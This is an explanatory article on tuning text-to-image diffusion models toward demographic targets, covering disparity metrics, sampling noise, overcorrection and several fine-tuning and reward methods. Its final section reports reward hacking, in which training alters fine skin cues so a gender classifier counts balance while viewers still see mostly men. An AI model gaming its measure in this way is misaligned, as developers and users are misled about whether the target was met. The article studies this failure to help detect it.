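# Overcorrection when diffusion models are tuned toward demographic targets

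## What is a demographic target, and when has an image generator overshot it?

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" specifies a profession but not gender, race or age, so the generator supplies them. Across many pictures, the frequencies of these traits are often lopsided. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, made 100 images of a programmer with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an openly available generator, using five phrasings that never mentioned gender. All 100 showed men. In 2023, about 22% of computer programmers in the United States workforce were women.

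Developers intervene because a popular generator repeats the same demographic skew for everyone who uses it. They choose a target mix, often half women and half men, and tune the model towards it. Sometimes the tuning overshoots the target or alters the results for a prompt that needed no correction. To tell when that has happened, one has to know what mix the developer wanted and how much the count varies by chance.

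### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most image generators whose workings are public are diffusion models. Training adds random noise to real images, step by step, until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to predict the added noise. Generation starts from pure random noise. The network estimates the noise in its input, and a procedure called the sampler subtracts part of that estimate. This repeats, typically a few dozen times, until an image is left. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end.

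The text encoder, a separate network, turns the prompt into numbers. The backbone, the network that removes the noise, receives those numbers at every step. In earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, the backbone is a U-Net, in which the text influences the image through cross-attention layers. *FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the move to transformers in newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. In these models, text and image influence each other inside the same layer, and a fairness method built around the U-Net's internals may rely on parts that no longer exist.

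Most systems also strengthen the prompt's effect with classifier-free guidance. At each step the backbone predicts the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + s × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

A larger s makes each image follow the prompt more closely and makes images from the same prompt more alike. Several fairness methods add further terms to the sum, such as one that points towards or away from "female".

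No setting in this procedure fixes the share of women. Each new random start with the same prompt gives a different person, so measuring the share requires generating many images and counting. The share also depends on choices unrelated to fairness, such as the number of denoising steps. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, varied that number while asking Stable Diffusion 2.1 for a portrait photo of a lawyer. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, even though the trained weights stayed the same. A before-and-after comparison therefore means little unless both sets of images are made with the same sampler settings.

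A developer can step in at four places:

- **The prompt.** Add "female" to some requests, or have a language model rewrite them.
- **The text encoder.** Retrain it, or edit the numbers it produces, so that "doctor" leans less towards men.
- **The backbone.** Change its weights, or shift the signals that pass through it.
- **Sampling.** Adjust the noise prediction at each step through guidance, and leave every weight as it was.

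### Targets and classifiers

A target distribution is the set of shares that a developer wants among the images made from a prompt. In *EquiSteer*, Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026) define it as a probability for each value of an attribute and set all the probabilities equal, so two genders get one half each. The shares can also be unequal. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) let the user choose them, and trained one model towards 75% young and 25% old faces with a loss that penalises distance from the chosen mix. People disagree about which mix a model should aim for, but a model can overshoot only if someone has set a target.

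The target has to hold for each prompt separately. Suppose a model depicts every nurse and dancer as a woman and every doctor and engineer as a man. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) uses this case to show that a bias measure pooled across occupations can be zero.

A demographic target applies only to some prompts. Gaintseva and colleagues want equal shares of each group for a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", but want the model's behaviour left unchanged for a specified prompt, such as "a photo of a male doctor". Prompts with an implied attribute fall between the two. "Pope", for example, doesn't specify a gender, but the office is open only to men.

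An attribute classifier usually does the counting. It takes a face and returns probabilities, say 0.93 for "woman" and 0.07 for "man". The people in these images do not exist and have no gender identity to check against, so a label describes only appearance, based on how the face compares with the labelled photographs in the classifier's training data. Gupta and Brown had one author check 50 images, and 48 of their classifier's labels matched the author's judgment. That is reassuring for a result like 100 men out of 100, but much less so for a result near one half.

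The categories are also coarse. Shen and colleagues used two genders, and they merged their dataset's seven race labels into four groups because their classifiers had difficulty distinguishing some of them. They warn that a classifier trained on faces ignores everything else about a person and may marginalise people with atypical features.

Demographic attributes can be hard to label reliably, even for people. In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues, 2025), two people labelled 1,200 generated images. They agreed on the gender of nurses more than nine times in ten, but on the age of chief executives in images from the unmodified model only about half the time. A claim that a model has overshot an age target is therefore weaker than the same claim about gender.

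### The disparity score and the effect of chance

Shen and colleagues score each prompt by taking every pair of groups, finding the gap between their frequencies, and averaging the gaps:

disparity = (sum of |freq(i) − freq(j)| over all pairs) ÷ (K(K − 1)/2)

K is the number of groups, and K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. Two groups make a single pair, so a split of 80% men and 20% women gives |0.8 − 0.2| = 0.6, while equal shares give zero.

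This score is awkward for studying overcorrection because it has no sign. A split of 80 men and 20 women scores 0.6, as does a split of 20 men and 80 women, so a model can overshoot its target without any change in its score. The score also assumes that the goal is equal shares, so a model that hits a 75/25 target exactly scores 0.5 rather than 0.

Even a balanced model will usually get a disparity score above zero by chance. If each image independently has a 50% chance of showing a woman, the share of women among n images has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n). Shen and colleagues made 60 images per prompt to measure gender, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.065. With two groups, the disparity score is twice the distance between the observed share and one half. That distance averages about 0.8 standard deviations, so the expected score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.065, or about 0.10. An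 exact split of 30 and 30 occurs in only about one batch in ten, and a batch of 37 women and 23 men, with a score of 0.23, is still unremarkable. Averaging over many prompts does not bring the expected score down to zero, because the score is an absolute value and so an excess of women on one prompt does not cancel an excess of men on another.

The same reasoning applies to more groups. With K groups, the highest possible score is 2/K, which occurs when every image shows the same group, so scores for attributes with different numbers of groups are not directly comparable. The last column gives the averages that Shen and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion 1.5 before tuning.

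| Attribute | Groups | Images per prompt | Highest possible score | Expected score of a balanced model | Untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Race | 4 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gender and race combined | 8 | 160 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The race score looks milder than the gender score and is in fact nearer its ceiling.

For "cardiologist", one of their test occupations, the untuned model had a gender disparity of 0 and the tuned model had 0.10. The increase could easily be due to chance, because 0.10 is a split of 33 to 27 in a batch of 60, a typical result for a model with no bias. To account for chance, Gupta and Brown attach a margin of about 9.8 percentage points to each share from 100 images. Sixteen of their 80 combinations of occupation and model fell within that margin of an even split, and they treat those results as indicative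 only.

Sampling variation can also make a generator that meets its target appear to miss it. *DebFilter* (2026) describes a method intended to make half the surgeons in generated images women. Women appeared in 13 of 120 images before the intervention and 56 of 120 after it. The second count is four below the target of 60, a difference of less than one standard deviation.

### Kinds of overcorrection

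The clearest failure is to pass the target. Kupssinskü and colleagues steered the generator SDXL away from words describing the person it usually produced. For nurses, these included "woman", "makeup" and "lipstick". By their annotators' count, the share of women among the nurses fell from 99.5% to 13%. This is stereotype reversal, in which the rare group becomes the dominant one, yet the disparity score improved from 0.99 to 0.74. For chief executives, they steered away from old age, and the elderly share fell from 55.75% to 0.5% while the young share rose from 1.25% to 87.5%. The disparity score over the three age groups worsened from about 0.36 to 0.58. The method pushes away from a concept without setting a target share, so the results can only be judged against an even split.

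A correction that always pushes in the same direction can also move outputs further from the target if they started past it. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) reports that adding debiasing instructions to prompts for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, moved occupations associated with men and with white people closer to neutral. The same approach strengthened the existing association of nurses and elementary school teachers with women.

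A reversed stereotype does not prove overcorrection, though. In Gupta and Brown's audit, only 22% of the social workers generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 were women, compared with 82% in the American workforce, even though they had added no fairness method. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, found that the prompt "a person, photorealistic" produced 99% women in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 63.7% men in OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Either an overshooting fairness measure or the training data could have produced the 99%, and Balestri's audit can't show which because it treats both systems as black boxes. Telling them apart requires knowing the share of women the model generated before the intervention.

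A generator can also overshoot by balancing gender when the prompt already states or implies one. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) call this over-diversification in *Beyond Overcorrection*. They tested a simple form of steering that adds "male" or "female" to every prompt at random, with equal probability. This is desirable for "CEO", but for "pope" it steers toward women half the time. Google suspended Gemini's image generation in February 2024 over this sort of error. Weaker steering doesn't solve the problem. Gaintseva and colleagues point out that a weak setting leaves the original skew in neutral prompts, while a strong one can override the word "male" in "a photo of a male nurse".

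The remaining failures are harder to spot because each group's count matches its target. Shen and colleagues guarded against a model that would meet its targets with young white women and old Black men. If each type made up half the images, gender, age and the two races would all be evenly split, but six of the eight possible combinations would never appear. This is a form of tokenism, because members of each group are included to meet the target and are all the same sort of person.

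The classifier used to measure the balance can also be wrong. When Shen and colleagues retrained the U-Net, some of the resulting faces looked like one gender to a human viewer while the classifier labelled them as the other. Those faces count towards the target but don't make the images look more balanced to viewers. Even when it improved the balance, retraining the U-Net could spoil the texture of facial skin.

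### Undercorrection in the same model

A model can overshoot in some respects and not in others. The tuned model that gave a near-even split of cardiologists only reduced the gender disparity for "portrait of a flamenco dancer" from 0.76 to 0.59. In the study by Kupssinskü and colleagues, a single set of firefighter images shows both overshoot and undershoot. Steering against whiteness cut the white share from 88.5% to 11.25% and raised the Black and Indian shares to 46.75% and 41.25%, but the Asian share rose only from zero to 0.75%. Almost all the firefighters were men both before and after steering.

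Too little variety seems to be the more common fault in current systems. Friedrich and colleagues tested nine generators on 60 prompts, some open and some with a gender or race fixed by language, history or custom. Nearly all of the generators kept to the fixed attributes but produced too little variety on the open prompts. The exception was Adobe's Firefly, which produced the most variety on the open prompts but also varied the fixed attributes more than any other generator.

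Even an explicit request can fail to override a generator's default. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, asked Qwen-Image, an openly available generator, for "a woman mover helping with relocation" and got a man in every image they sampled. They also rated how stereotyped the images for neutral prompts were, on a scale of 0 to 5, and GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 both averaged above 3. These averages show that the same defaults appear in generators from different companies, but they do not describe prompts in general, because the prompts were ones on which Qwen-Image had already leaned towards the stereotype.

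## How does fine-tuning pull a model toward its target?

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a narrower task. Ordinary diffusion training can't correct a model that generates too many male doctors, because it scores each image separately and the imbalance exists only across many images. A fairness loss therefore has to measure the imbalance across a batch of images and convert it into a separate correction for each one.

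Shen and colleagues devised such a loss in 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Most ideas in later fine-tuning work are easiest to understand by comparison with it.

### From a skewed batch to a target for each face

A training step uses a single prompt and goes like this:

1. The model, in its current state, generates N images.
2. A face detector crops the largest face in each image, and the attribute classifier returns its probabilities for that face.
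3. The training program draws N labels at random from the target distribution. It gives one label to each image, choosing the assignment that would require the smallest total change in the classifier's outputs.
4. It averages over all possible draws to find how often each image receives each label.
5. An image that nearly always receives the same label gets that label as its target. The rest have no target in this step.

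Matching labels to images at the lowest total cost is an optimal transport problem, named after the old puzzle of moving earth from heaps to holes with the least work. Write p(i) for the classifier's probabilities for image i, and u for the drawn labels, each with a 1 for its own class and 0 elsewhere. Then:

assignment a = the matching that minimises Σ |p(i) − u(a(i))|

q(i) = the average of u(a(i)) over random draws of the labels

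target y(i) = the class with the largest entry in q(i)

confidence c(i) = the size of that entry

The distributional alignment loss is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the target, counted only where the confidence reaches a threshold C:

L_align = (1/N) × Σ −log(classifier's probability for y(i)), over images with c(i) ≥ C

Suppose a batch has four images, with male probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the target is half men and half women. Each draw picks four labels by coin toss. The assignment that requires the least change gives the "woman" labels to the faces that look least male, so the 0.4 image is labeled "woman" whenever the draw contains at least one "woman" label, while the 0.95 image is labeled "woman" only if all four labels are.

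| Male probability | "Woman" labels needed | Chance of the label "woman" | Target | Confidence | Used when C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 1/16 | man | 0.94 | yes |
| 0.90 | 3 or more | 5/16 | man | 0.69 | no |
| 0.80 | 2 or more | 11/16 | woman | 0.69 | no |
| 0.40 | 1 or more | 15/16 | woman | 0.94 | yes |

The loss is (−ln 0.95 − ln 0.60) ÷ 4, or about 0.14, and nearly all of it comes from the last image. Neither target requires changing a face's gender, because the classifier already labeled the first face a man and the last a woman. This is sensible because even a perfectly balanced model produces three or more men in four images 5 times out of 16, so the batch is poor evidence of a skew.

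Larger batches give stronger evidence. Shen and colleagues used 24 images per batch when they balanced gender, with the threshold at 0.8. By the same coin-toss arithmetic, the ten least male-looking faces get the target "woman", the ten most male-looking get "man", and the four in the middle get no target. If the batch has 22 men and 2 women, eight of the men get the target "woman", and the reverse happens with 22 women and 2 men. If the batch has 10 to 14 women, no face has to change gender.

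So the loss pulls in both directions, with some slack around the target. This is the main protection against stereotype reversal, because the loss reverses its push when a batch contains too many women. A method that only pushes towards women has no mechanism for stopping at one half.

Shen and colleagues rejected a simpler design, which would require exactly 12 men and 12 women in each batch, as too strict for a small sample. A balanced model produces an exact 12–12 split in only 16% of batches, so the fixed rule would push at least one face to change gender in the other 84%, compared with about 31% when labels are sampled. The fixed rule is also unstable near the dividing line. If two faces there have male probabilities of 0.80 and 0.81, a tiny change in either can swap their targets. The confidence threshold keeps fine-tuning from pushing such faces to change.

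Cross-entropy still has a weakness inside the slack zone. It reaches zero only when the classifier is certain, so it pushes a face that scores 0.60 for "woman" toward features that raise the classifier's score, even if the batch is perfectly balanced.

### Holding the rest of the image in place

With the alignment loss alone, fine-tuning could change anything else about an image as long as the classifier gave the right output. Shen and colleagues add two losses to limit those changes.

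The image-preserving loss compares each new image with one that a frozen copy of the original model makes from the same prompt and the same random noise. Two networks, CLIP (trained on images and their captions) and DINO (trained on images alone), each convert both images into lists of numbers. The loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, summed over both networks.

A uniform penalty on image changes would work against the alignment loss, because turning a man into a woman changes the image. The weight therefore depends on whether the face needs to change. In the gender experiment, it is 8 if the original image already belongs to the target class. Otherwise it is 1.6 outside the face and 0.32 on the face itself. The weight is thus 25 times as large for a face that needs no change as for one that does, which discourages the model from converting more men than the target requires.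 For race, the corresponding weights are 6, 3.6 and 1.08. The gap is narrower, so even faces that have to change race must stay fairly close to the originals.

The face-realism loss penalises the distance between the generated face and the most similar face in a collection of photographs of real people. Without it, the alignment loss could distort a face until the classifier's prediction changed. Only the image-preserving loss applies to an image with no detectable face.

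### Why the exact gradient fails

These losses apply to the finished image, but the model's weights act at every denoising step. Adjusting the weights requires the gradient, which is how much the loss changes for a small change in each weight. Shen and colleagues first tried to compute it exactly. As a test, they tuned a prompt to reproduce one fixed image, and after 1,000 iterations the loss had not fallen.

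The formula shows why. Let z0 be the finished image in compressed form, θ the weights, and ε(t) the noise that the backbone predicts at step t. Sampling counts down from t = 1,000, which is pure noise, to t = 1. Then:

dz0/dθ = −Σ A(t) × B(t) × ∂ε(t)/∂θ

A(t) is a number that depends only on the noise schedule. B(t) accounts for knock-on effects: a different noise prediction at step t changes the input to the next step, which changes the prediction there, and so on to the end. It is a product with one factor for every remaining step:

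B(t) = Π over s < t of (I − k(s) × ∂ε(s)/∂z(s))

where I is the identity matrix and k(s) is another number from the schedule. For the earliest steps of sampling, this product has almost a thousand factors. If each one stretched its input by just 1%, together they would stretch it about 20,000 times. The early steps then swamp the rest of the sum, and their contribution varies so wildly from one image to the next that the average gives no usable direction.

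The remedy is blunt. Shen and colleagues replace every B(t) with the identity matrix and every A(t) with 1:

adjusted gradient = −Σ ∂ε(t)/∂θ

Each step now counts equally, and the calculation treats the noisy image entering a step as a constant. The result is no longer the true gradient, so the support for using it is experimental. In the test with the fixed image, removing B(t) was enough to lower the loss, and also setting A(t) to 1 made training steadier. In practice, training uses a fast sampler that needs only about 20 steps, and the number varies between 19 and 23 so that the model doesn't adapt to one schedule.

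### Results on occupations

Shen and colleagues ran their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "a photo of the face of a [occupation], a person", using 1,000 occupations for training and 50 others for testing. They trained the text encoder through LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added beside them. They chose the text encoder because retraining the U-Net had side effects on faces. The gender run took 10,000 iterations, or about 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and they kept the best version saved during training.

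*LightFair* (2025) also applies LoRA to the text encoder. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, and researchers have debiased CLIP for classification by training its text and image encoders together. *LightFair* warns that putting the resulting text encoder into Stable Diffusion often produces meaningless noise, because the U-Net can't use the altered embeddings.

Balancing gender alone lowered the average gender disparity across the test occupations from 0.67 to 0.23. For a single prompt, that is like moving from an 84–16 split to about 62–38. Balancing gender and race together lowered the gender score to 0.16 and the race score from 0.42 to 0.09. Perfectly balanced models would average about 0.10 for gender and 0.06 for race, so the jointly tuned model came close to the lowest scores expected from samples of this size. It isn't clear why gender disparity fell further in the joint run,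 because that run also used larger batches, more iterations and a classifier with different training data.

None of the older methods in the comparison did nearly as well on gender. Adding a sentence to the prompt about everyone being able to do the job gave a gender disparity of 0.56. Concept Algebra, which edits the noise prediction, was the best alternative at 0.47. DebiasVL, which removes a gender direction from the text encoder's output, raised the disparity to 0.98, so almost every occupation showed only one gender. Its results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. With the shorter prompt "A photo of a [occupation]." and the same 1,000 training occupations, it lowered the disparity from 0.61 to 0.38.

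These figures are averages over occupations, and individual prompts differ a lot. The gender scores behind the 0.23 have a standard deviation of 0.16, about twice what chance alone would give a balanced model. Some occupations must therefore be well away from an even split, though the unsigned score can't tell on which side. The following prompts are among those that Shen and colleagues illustrate, all for the model tuned on gender and race together:

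| Prompt | Wording | Gender disparity, before and after | Race disparity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronics repairer | as in training | 0.84 → 0.11 | 0.48 → 0.10 |
| Geologist | as in training | 0.23 → 0.01 | 0.47 → 0.11 |
| Senator | as in training | 0.87 → 0.17 | 0.49 → 0.33 |
| "A chef in a white coat leans on a table" | free | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.45 → 0.32 |
| "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." | free | 0.80 → 0.23 | 0.45 → 0.31 |
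| "English writer and essayist" | free | 0.86 → 0.37 | 0.50 → 0.38 |

Across 40 freely worded prompts about occupations, the average gender disparity fell from 0.60 to 0.32, while the race disparity fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. The race correction in particular seems tied to the wording of the training prompts. "English writer" may be a special case, since a reader could reasonably take "English" as a hint about ethnicity.

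### Learning from preferences between sets

Another approach starts from preference tuning, which developers already use to make images more attractive. A person picks the better of two images, and training makes the model more likely to produce images like the one picked. Like ordinary training, this form of tuning is useless for balancing demographics, because a picture of a male doctor is neither better nor worse than one of a female doctor.

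*PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) compares sets of images instead. SDXL, the generator it tunes, made only 6 women in 100 images of a doctor and none in 100 images of an engineer, so sampling until a balanced set appears is impractical. *PopAlign* therefore builds the winning set with more specific prompts, such as "Asian male engineer" and "female engineer", and the losing set with the neutral prompt. During training, both sets carry the neutral prompt as their caption, so the model learns to produce the kind of variety for "engineer" that it previously produced only for detailed prompts.

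The objective is to maximise

log logistic( β × log[π(W)/π0(W)] − β × log[π(L)/π0(L)] )

Here π is the probability that the model being tuned gives to a set, π0 is the probability under the original model, W and L are the winning and losing sets, and β controls how far the tuned model may differ from the original. The logistic function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Handling whole sets at once would take too much computing, so Li and colleagues derive a lower bound that handles one image and one denoising step at a time. Training on this bound in effect raises the probability of every image in a winning set and lowers the probability of every image in a losing set.

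This objective does not measure how many women the model currently produces, so it limits overshoot only indirectly. The winning set contains men too, and if their probabilities dropped, the pressure to restore them would grow. The logistic function also flattens out, so an image that is already much more likely than before receives little further push. How close the model gets to an even split depends on β and on the length of training. Li and colleagues tried β values of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000, and found that a stronger penalty gave better images but left more of the skew. They also varied the relative weight of the winning and losing images. Giving more weight to the losing images made the training collapse, while favouring the winning images brought the groups closer together but lowered quality somewhat.

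Training used 300 neutral prompts and testing used 100 others, with 100 images each. The measure is the distance between the ideal group shares and the average classifier probabilities. For gender, it fell from 0.417 to 0.184; splits of roughly 80–20 and 63–37 would give these values. For race, it fell from 0.666 to 0.258. Training on the winning images alone reduced the distance only to 0.307 for gender and 0.471 for race.

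A toy experiment gives one reason to prefer the two-sided version. Li and colleagues set up a distribution with three clusters: a common group, a rare group, and unrelated content such as trees, for which they supplied no training examples. Plain training on the winners and PopAlign both evened out the two groups, but plain training also eliminated the third cluster. PopAlign preserved it by penalizing departures from the original model.

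*On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (2025) presents a related loss for models that handle text and images in one network. Unlike PopAlign, it doesn't label one group's image as the winner. Training begins with a balanced dataset and then penalises any difference between the model's preferences for images of different groups. The penalty grows whichever group the model prefers, so it resists overshoot more directly than PopAlign does.

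### The smallest change that meets the target

Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, put the problem in its most general form. Of all the models that meet the target, they look for the one closest to the original. Their "relax" loss has a term for each half of that description:

loss = (share − target)² + λ × (distance from the original model)

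The squared term grows as the share moves away from the target in either direction. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For any λ above zero, the distance term keeps the share slightly below the target, so this loss tends to undercorrect.

Like the disparity score, the squared term averages above zero even for a balanced model, so Smith and colleagues subtract an estimate of the part due to chance. With 24 images and a target of one half, that part averages about 0.01. After the subtraction, a model that meets its target has an average penalty of zero.

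Their mathematics also shows what the ideal correction looks like. If women make up 10% of the original model's doctors and the target is 50%, the model that meets the target while staying closest to the original multiplies the probability of every image of a woman by the same factor, which is 9 relative to images of men. Women become more frequent but the mix of women is unchanged, so if the original model drew all its female doctors young and smiling, the corrected model will too.

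A second version of the method computes that factor in advance from a sample of the original model's images and uses it as a fixed reward. This is riskier for rare groups. Suppose women appear in 10% of the original model's images, but a sample of 20 happens to include only one. The method would estimate a factor of 19 instead of 9, and about 68% of the tuned model's images would show women. Smith and colleagues found this version accurate when the sample was large enough.

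They count Shen and colleagues' method as one of only two earlier procedures for tuning a generative model towards a constraint on its outputs as a whole, and they aim for a method that works on more kinds of model. They tested theirs on image generators, language models and models that design proteins.

### Rewards for newer generators

Fine-tuning of transformer-based generators has moved to reinforcement learning. The model makes a group of images, a program gives each one a reward, and an update makes the high-scoring images more likely. The reward can be any number, so no gradient has to pass through the classifier.

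Fair-GRPO, a method that Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, applied to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, computes the reward from a count. If N(k) of the N images in a group show category k, each of them earns

reward = log( (N − N(k)) / N(k) )

with a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero. In a group of 18 men and 2 women, each woman earns +2.2 and each man −2.2. At 10 and 10, everyone earns zero. If the model drifts to 12 women and 8 men, each woman earns −0.4, so the reward changes sign exactly at the target. For attributes with more than two categories, Chen and colleagues subtract the average over categories so that the balance point stays at zero. They also clip extreme values.

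When rewards are based on counts, a set of images with no Indian faces has no image to reward for being Indian. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and proposes MultiMaxPO as an alternative. MultiMaxPO keeps the classifier's probability for every category, finds the highest score in the set for each category, and adds up these maxima. An image is rewarded only where it raises a maximum, so a face with even a moderate score for a missing group is valuable, while the tenth clear example of a common group adds almost nothing.

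The objective is highest when images are split evenly across the categories the developer has listed. In a set of k images, a group with share q appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k, which rises with q at the rate k(1 − q)^(k−1). With two genders, sets of two images and 10% women, the rate is 1.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so training increases the share of women. The rates are equal at 50% women, and above that the rate is higher for men. With sets of one image, the objective is constant, so training doesn't pull the model toward any split.

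Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,080 prompts about an unspecified person and tested it on 200 occupations, with 16 images for each occupation. They report a Fairness Score, which is 1 when the groups have equal shares of all the images pooled. The score for five racial categories rose from 0.49 to 0.77, as measured by FairFace, a classifier not used in training. With their version of the counting reward, modelled on Fair-GRPO, the score reached 0.56.

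The shares behind the 0.77 are uneven. In one run, white faces fell from 57% to 27%, while Black faces rose from 3% to 8%, still far below the target of 20%. Latino faces, already above the target at 24%, rose to 31%. That overshoot is uncertain because the study's three classifiers agree on no more than about a quarter of the images that FairFace labels Indian or Latino.

If every occupation had the same group shares as the pooled images, about 65% of the 16-image batches would include all five groups. Only 19% did, up from 9% before training. Many occupations must therefore still lean strongly towards particular groups. Pooling understates the imbalance because these leanings partly cancel out.

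### Prompts outside the training set

All of these objectives measure balance on the training prompts, and their restraints apply only to those prompts. The effect on other prompts depends on how the weight changes generalize.

Onoda and colleagues found that training for balance can make a nearly balanced model less balanced. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on gender alone. Before training, its images of the test occupations were already close to even, at about 51–49 by the classifier that supplied the reward. Training with the counting reward, which is meant to produce balance, pushed the split to about 63–37. By FairFace's count, it went from 59–41 to 70–30. MultiMaxPO increased the imbalance much less, ending at about 53–47 by the first classifier and 60–40 by FairFace.

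The same experiment on FLUX.1-dev, another transformer-based generator, shows the cause. The original model generated 91% women on the neutral training prompts, such as those about "a person", but 65% men on the test occupations. Training on the neutral prompts correctly pushed the model toward men, but the push carried over to occupations where men were already overrepresented. The counting reward raised the share of men there to 71%, while MultiMaxPO left it at 65%. Each reward had the effect its formula implies on the training prompts, and the classifiers were not at fault, since they agreed on gender in about 98% of the images. When Onoda and colleagues trained on 200 other occupations instead, both methods improved the balance, and MultiMaxPO brought it to about 60–40.

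A two-sided loss therefore protects only the prompts it measures. Shen and colleagues were less exposed to this failure because their training and test prompts for occupations used the same wording. But they trained only on a template filled in with an occupation, so no term in the loss penalises the model for changing its images of "a male nurse" or of a named celebrity. They checked a small set of general prompts afterwards by eye. The effect did extend to pictures of several people. When the prompt asked for two people in an occupation, the gender disparity of the largest face fell from 0.46 to 0.26.

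PopAlign makes images from specific prompts but relabels them with neutral ones, so the model never trains on a caption such as "female engineer". Li and colleagues separately tested prompts that specify gender and race. The original SDXL showed the requested gender and race in 99.8% of images, and the tuned model did so in 98.0%. The drop is small, but failures rose from about 1 image in 500 to 1 in 50. A model trained on the winning images alone did worse, at 95.1%. Li and colleagues excluded prompts with a historical setting, such as "the president of the United States in the 1800s", arguing that people disagree about what a fair picture would be.

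The guidance scale can also differ between training and use. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) compares low and high scales on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, and finds that stronger guidance amplifies the gender skew of occupations, by different amounts for those that skew male and those that skew female. A model that meets its target at one scale could therefore miss it at another. PopAlign seems fairly robust to this, since raising the scale increased the skew of the original SDXL but made little difference to the tuned version.

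Onoda and colleagues also checked whether the race training had taught the model to put people everywhere. On 80 prompts unrelated to people, such as landscapes and empty rooms, people appeared in 1.6% of the images, compared with 2.2% before training. They did not run the equivalent check on prompts whose context implies a particular group, and they state that an equal target does not suit those prompts.

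## When does training satisfy the classifier without changing who is shown?

Every method in the last section relies on a classifier to label gender and race. The developer wants viewers to see women in half the pictures, but the loss or reward measures only how often the classifier outputs "woman". The two usually agree because a classifier trained on photographs picks up many of the cues that people use, such as hair and jaw shape. It may also respond to details that people barely notice, such as fine skin texture. Changes too small to see can flip an image classifier's output, and researchers call images altered in this way adversarial examples.

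Suppose a generator makes 80 men and 20 women in every 100 images of a doctor, and training alters the skin of 30 of the men so that the classifier labels them as women. The classifier now counts 50 men and 50 women, so the disparity score is zero, but anyone looking at the images still sees 80 men. This is reward hacking, in which a model improves its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

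### Which part of the model to train

How easily this happens seems to depend on which parameters the training can change. Shen and colleagues used their distributional alignment loss to train four sets of parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The smallest was five soft tokens, which are trainable lists of numbers placed before the prompt as if they were words, while the model's weights stay fixed. The other runs used LoRA on the text encoder, the U-Net, or both. The similarity columns compare each image with the one the original model makes from the same prompt and noise, where 1 means identical as measured by CLIP or DINO.

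| Part trained | Gender disparity | CLIP similarity | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | – | – |
| Five soft tokens | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Training the U-Net caused the damaged skin and mismatched gender labels mentioned earlier, although by these numbers the best choice is to train it together with the text encoder, or alone if keeping the original picture matters most. The lead author found the mismatched faces by looking through generated images and marking those whose predicted gender differed from the author's own impression. Because this is one person's judgment and the paper gives no rate, the marked faces show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

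For the average disparity to fall from 0.67 to 0.22, at least 22 images in every 100 must get a different gender label. Training the text encoder changed about as many labels, but the U-Net's images stayed much closer to the originals, as measured by similarity scores. The U-Net may have learned to turn a man into a woman while leaving the rest of the picture alone, or some of its edits may have changed little besides the cues that the classifier responds to. We can't tell from the averages which explanation is right, and both may be partly true, but the marked faces are what we would expect from the second. Shen and colleagues warn against treating high similarity as a success. They mention two older methods that kept images close to the originals but did little for balance, and point out that showing more people from minority groups requires some visible change.

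They recommend training the language side (the prompt or the text encoder) first, so that the model keeps a whole picture of what a woman or a Black person looks like instead of "manipulating low-level pixels to signal gender and race". Training the text encoder changes only the description that the U-Net receives. The frozen U-Net learned to turn descriptions into people from millions of captioned images, so a description nearer to "woman" tends to change the hair, face and clothes together. It never learned a description that means "the same man, with skin that a classifier takes for a woman's". A trainable U-Net needs no such description to make that change, because it controls the fine detail directly.

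This is a good argument for a preference, but not a guarantee. Training can also push soft tokens and text embeddings to values that no real prompt would produce, and nobody knows in advance what images the U-Net will generate from them.

### Does reinforcement learning avoid the problem?

The alignment loss gives training unusually good information about how to fool the classifier. Its gradient passes through the classifier, so it indicates which pixel changes would raise the "woman" score fastest. Reinforcement learning uses only each image's final score, so it has to find improvements by trial and error.

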